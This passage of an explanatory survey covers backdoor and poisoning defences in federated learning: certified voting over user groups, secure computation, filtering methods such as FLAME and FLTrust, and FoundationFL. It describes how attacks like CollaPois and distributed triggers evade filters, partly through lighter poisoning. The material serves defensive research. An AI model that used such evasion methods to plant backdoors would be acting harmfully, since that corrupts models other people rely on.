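- If attackers are a fixed share of the users and each model needs only a fixed number of users, the number of models grows linearly. With one sixth of the users as attackers and at least four users per model, the calculated number is four models for 12 users, six for 24 and ten for 48.
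- If both are fixed shares of the users, the number of models grows exponentially.

The next table shows the third case, in which one sixth of the users are attackers and each model is trained on half of all users. The construction divides the users into blocks of three, which gives 4, 8 and 16 blocks.

| Users | Attackers | Users per model | Models (calculated) | Models each user joins (calculated) |
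|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 6 | C(4, 2) = 6 | 3 |
| 24 | 4 | 12 | C(8, 4) = 70 | 35 |
| 48 | 8 | 24 | C(16, 8) = 12,870 | 6,435 |

With 96 users, the code would need about 600 million models.

A better code might need fewer models, but a counting argument shows that it would still need many. With 48 users, there are about 377 million possible sets of eight attackers. A model trained on 24 users stays clean only if all eight attackers are among the other 24, which is true of about 735,000 of these sets. The server therefore needs at least 514 models to have a clean one for every possible set of attackers. The same calculation gives minimums of 22 models for 24 users and five for 12, so the minimum also grows quickly.

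Qiao and colleagues conclude that no scalable scheme can both give each model a large share of the data and tolerate a large share of attackers. They call this a fundamental limitation of subset aggregation and say their method is mostly useful against a small number of attackers.

Disjoint groups keep the number of models small, but each model trains on less data. With 48 users and eight attackers, 17 groups are enough if every model trained without an attacker predicts correctly. Each model then learns from fewer than three users on average.

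### Secure computation and hidden updates

In some systems, training many models is faster than training a single model under secure multiparty computation, which is very slow. SafeNet avoids most of that training because each owner trains a model on its own machines.

Chaudhari and colleagues compared SafeNet with a single jointly trained model, using four servers, ten owners and a small neural network on Fashion-MNIST. Training the single model on all the owners' hidden data took about 1,392 seconds per epoch. SafeNet's secure computation took 356 seconds in total, however many epochs the owners trained for. At ten epochs, SafeNet was 39 times faster and the servers exchanged about 36 times less data. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 84.4% for SafeNet and 84.1% for the single model.

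These figures exclude the owners' local training, which is ordinary computation. They are also a poor guide to federated learning in general, where training one model involves no such cryptography.

Prediction took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5. At ten epochs, SafeNet saves about 13,600 seconds of training, so the slower predictions would cancel out the time saved after roughly 600,000 inputs.

Voting can also limit what the system's answers reveal about an owner. Replacing one owner's model changes at most two vote counts, each by one. The servers can hide a change this small by adding random noise to the counts. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that this gives user-level differential privacy, meaning that the probability of any answer barely depends on one owner's data. However, the noise makes the security certificate probabilistic. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1), the noise has a standard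 deviation of nearly three votes per class, which is a lot when only 20 models vote.

In federated learning, an individual update can reveal a good deal about a user's data. Secure aggregation addresses this by having users mask their updates so that the server can recover only their sum. Raj P V and colleagues note that a server can inspect individual updates only without this protection.

To cluster users, the server in CARVY-FL must inspect their individual updates, and the clusters reveal which users hold similar data. Once it has formed the groups, the server could use secure aggregation within each one.

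Disjoint groups based on hashed IDs do not have this conflict if each group uses plain averaging. Small groups still weaken secure aggregation, because a sum over two users hides much less than a sum over 100. In a group of two, each member can find the other's update by subtracting its own from the sum. If a hash randomly assigns 1,000 users to 500 groups, about 135 users will be alone in a group, where the sum is their own update. Chaudhari and colleagues make the same criticism of groups of one in federated learning, where a malicious server could try to reconstruct the user's data.

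Single-model defences often have this conflict too. Krum and most methods that filter out suspicious users compare individual updates. Chaudhari and colleagues object to inspecting individual updates because it leaks private information.

### The case for defending one model

A single model learns from every user, so its training covers every class that any user holds. It takes one query per prediction and fits on a phone, and the server does not have to choose the number of groups.

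The server can limit attackers in two ways. It can bound their influence, for example by shrinking every update above a certain size (clipping) or by using a trimmed mean. Clipping stops the simple attack in which one user multiplies its update by the number of participants. The server can also look for suspicious updates and leave them out of the average (filtering).

Cao and colleagues' tests with real attacks give this position some support. A single model generally did as well as the vote or better when there were few attackers, and worse when there were many. The exception was FLTrust, which relies on the server's small clean dataset. With it, both the single model and the vote stayed robust.

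In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test of filtering. They tried nine methods on five image datasets and one table of loan records. In their standard setting, 30% of the users were malicious, each poisoned 20% of its data, and the server picked 25 of the 100 users in each round. The attackers used a distributed backdoor, in which each attacker trains on only part of the trigger pattern. Ye and colleagues counted a defence as successful if the backdoor worked on fewer than 20% of triggered inputs and ordinary accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points.

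The table summarises the uneven settings. "Added noise" means that users' images carry different amounts of random noise but the classes are evenly spread.

| Defence | What it compares | Where it worked | Backdoor success where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Distances between whole updates | Most settings | 92% at alpha = 0.1 |
| FreqFed | Distances between updates converted to frequencies | Most settings | 93% at alpha = 0.1 |
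| FLDetector | Each update with a prediction from the user's previous one | Most settings | 96% at alpha = 0.1 |
| FLShield | Losses on other users' examples, by class | Most settings | Above 93% at alpha = 0.1 and with two classes per user |
| FoolsGold | How alike users' last-layer updates are | Added noise, unequal amounts of data | Above 92% with uneven classes |
| CrowdGuard | Models' internal activations on other users' examples | Added noise | Above 90% |
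| FL-Defender | Last-layer updates with the median | Loan records | Above 95% with uneven classes |
| FLTrust | Updates with one from the server's clean data | Poor overall | Above 92% |
| Multi-metrics | Summed distances between updates | Poor overall | Generally above 90% |

When single-model defenses succeed, they can cover more attackers than a vote could. FLAME and FreqFed worked on CIFAR-10 with 30 attackers among 100 users, even when each user held only two classes. A vote certified against 30 attackers would need at least 61 disjoint groups, which leaves fewer than 1.7 users per model on average. Each model would train on so little data, from so few classes, that the vote would usually be wrong even without an attack.

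But the better filters failed when the classes were very uneven, and harder tasks caused more failures. On CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more varied images, almost all the defences failed in almost all settings. FLShield failed there even when the data were evenly spread. Larger networks also made the filters fail more often.

Ye and colleagues then made the data gradually more uneven. Each of the three best defences stopped working once the data became uneven enough, which for FLAME on CIFAR-10 happened around alpha = 0.4. Ye and colleagues recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield for mildly uneven data, but are pessimistic about filtering as a general answer to backdoors.

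### Why an honest user can resemble an attacker

Most of these filters assume that honest updates resemble each other and malicious ones stand out. Uneven data undermine this assumption, because an honest user with unusual data also sends an unusual update.

Suppose one user holds equal numbers of all ten digits, stamps a trigger on a fifth of its images and relabels them as "0". Then 28% of its images have the label "0", compared with 50% for an honest user who holds only 0s and 1s in equal numbers. Training raises the score for "0" more for the honest user than for the attacker, so a filter that compares these scores would rank the honest user as more suspicious.

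Methods that test each user's model on other people's examples have a similar problem. An honest model trained mostly on cats labels many unfamiliar animals as "cat", so on those examples it resembles a backdoored model that favours its target class. Ye and colleagues found this in CrowdGuard, where the activations of honest and malicious models became hard to tell apart once users held different classes.

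Unequal amounts of data can also mislead a filter. An honest user with few images trains a model that overfits them and behaves oddly on other images, while a malicious user's update looks more normal if it was trained on few images, because it carries only a faint trace of the backdoor.

In the extreme case, each honest user holds a single class. Ye and colleagues paired this with an attack in which malicious users give unusual images a false label. Every user, honest or malicious, then assigns one label to images that nobody else has, and other users cannot check the label. FLDetector and FLShield rated the attackers as more trustworthy than the honest users, because the shared model had learned more from the attackers' consistent updates than from the honest users' scattered ones.

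FoolsGold was the only defence to succeed in this test. It looks for users who are too similar to one another, and these attackers all had the same kind of images. Ye and colleagues expect attackers to get around it easily by adding random noise to their updates.

As with tracking codes, removing an honest user by mistake can also cost the model its only examples of a class.

### Bounding influence when data are uneven

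A server can limit how much any update affects the average without trying to identify attackers. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, FoundationFL, in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*. They argue that differences in users' data make honest updates so varied that a malicious one can pass as normal, even under a trimmed mean or a median. FoundationFL therefore makes the set of updates more uniform before applying one of these rules.

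In each round, the server finds the largest and smallest values that users sent for each parameter. It picks the update farthest from both extremes, adds several copies of it to the real updates, and takes the trimmed mean or median of them all.

Suppose five users send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0 for one parameter. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, is about 0.47. If the server first adds five copies of 0.3, the value farthest from both extremes, the trimmed mean falls to about 0.36 because the two high values have less influence.

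Fang and colleagues report that FoundationFL performed significantly better than existing robust methods in tests with 6 datasets, 12 attacks and 10 aggregation rules. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, training with FoundationFL converges with high probability to the model it would have reached without an attack.

That proof, like the theory behind other robust averaging rules, does not certify the label of any particular input. The method also reduces the influence of unusual honest users. If 0.9 and 1.0 came from the only two users with examples of a rare class, the extra copies of 0.3 would make that class harder to learn.

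An attacker can also exploit uneven data without sending large updates. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, describe such an attack, CollaPois. The attacker first trains a complete backdoored model, w_bad, and gives it to all the users it controls. Whenever the server selects one of them, that user sends

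ψ × (w_bad − w)

where w is the current shared model and ψ is a random number between 0 and 1. The model replacement attack multiplies the same difference by n/k to take over at once. CollaPois shrinks it and relies on repetition.

Malicious updates all point towards the same model, but when users' data differ, honest updates point in different directions and partly cancel out. As a rough guide, 100 equal-sized updates in unrelated directions add up to as much as ten in the same direction. Lai and colleagues derive a limit on how many malicious users the attack needs, and the number falls as honest users' data become more varied.

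When the attacker controlled 0.5% of users, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time on 15% of honest users, despite robust training. If it had failed completely on everyone else, the average success rate would have been only about 11%, which could make the defence look effective. Users whose data resembled the attackers' were at greater risk. Lai and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for individual users as well as averages.

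The test includes personalised federated learning, in which each user adapts the shared model to their own data. Ye and colleagues suggest personalisation as a safer alternative to filtering, because training on a user's own data may gradually remove the backdoor. Lai and colleagues found that the CollaPois attack could evade defences with or without personalisation.

If 0.5% of 1,000 users are attackers, there are five attackers. In a vote over 500 disjoint groups of users, they cannot change any answer that leads by more than ten votes, whether they use CollaPois or another attack.

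### How far to trust a successful test

FLTrust's results have differed sharply between tests. It kept a single model robust in Cao and colleagues' experiments, which used MNIST, moderately uneven data and 100 clean examples drawn from the same training set. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on uneven data, it typically caught only 45% to 55% of the malicious users, and the backdoor worked more than 92% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between the server's clean data and honest users' data.

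Attackers can also weaken their attack to get past a filter. With two classes per user, FLAME stopped attackers who made three or more passes through their data each round, but failed when they made only one. FoolsGold stopped them when they poisoned 40% or 50% of their data, but failed at 20%. Lighter poisoning leaves a weaker signal in each update, and the backdoor can still build up over many rounds. Testing only the more aggressive settings would have made both filters look effective.

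A certificate covers all of these choices, but only for up to k attackers. If 30% of a system's users may be malicious, no useful certificate is available, so a filter that has passed good tests may be better.

A server can also use both kinds of defence by applying a robust rule within each group, but the groups have to be large enough for the rule to be defined. Krum, trimmed mean and median are not defined for groups of two, so Cao and colleagues used 200 groups instead of 500 when they compared such rules.

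This combination fits poorly with groups mixed by data type. When a group has one user of each type, its honest members send very different updates, so a filter has no cluster of normal updates to compare against.
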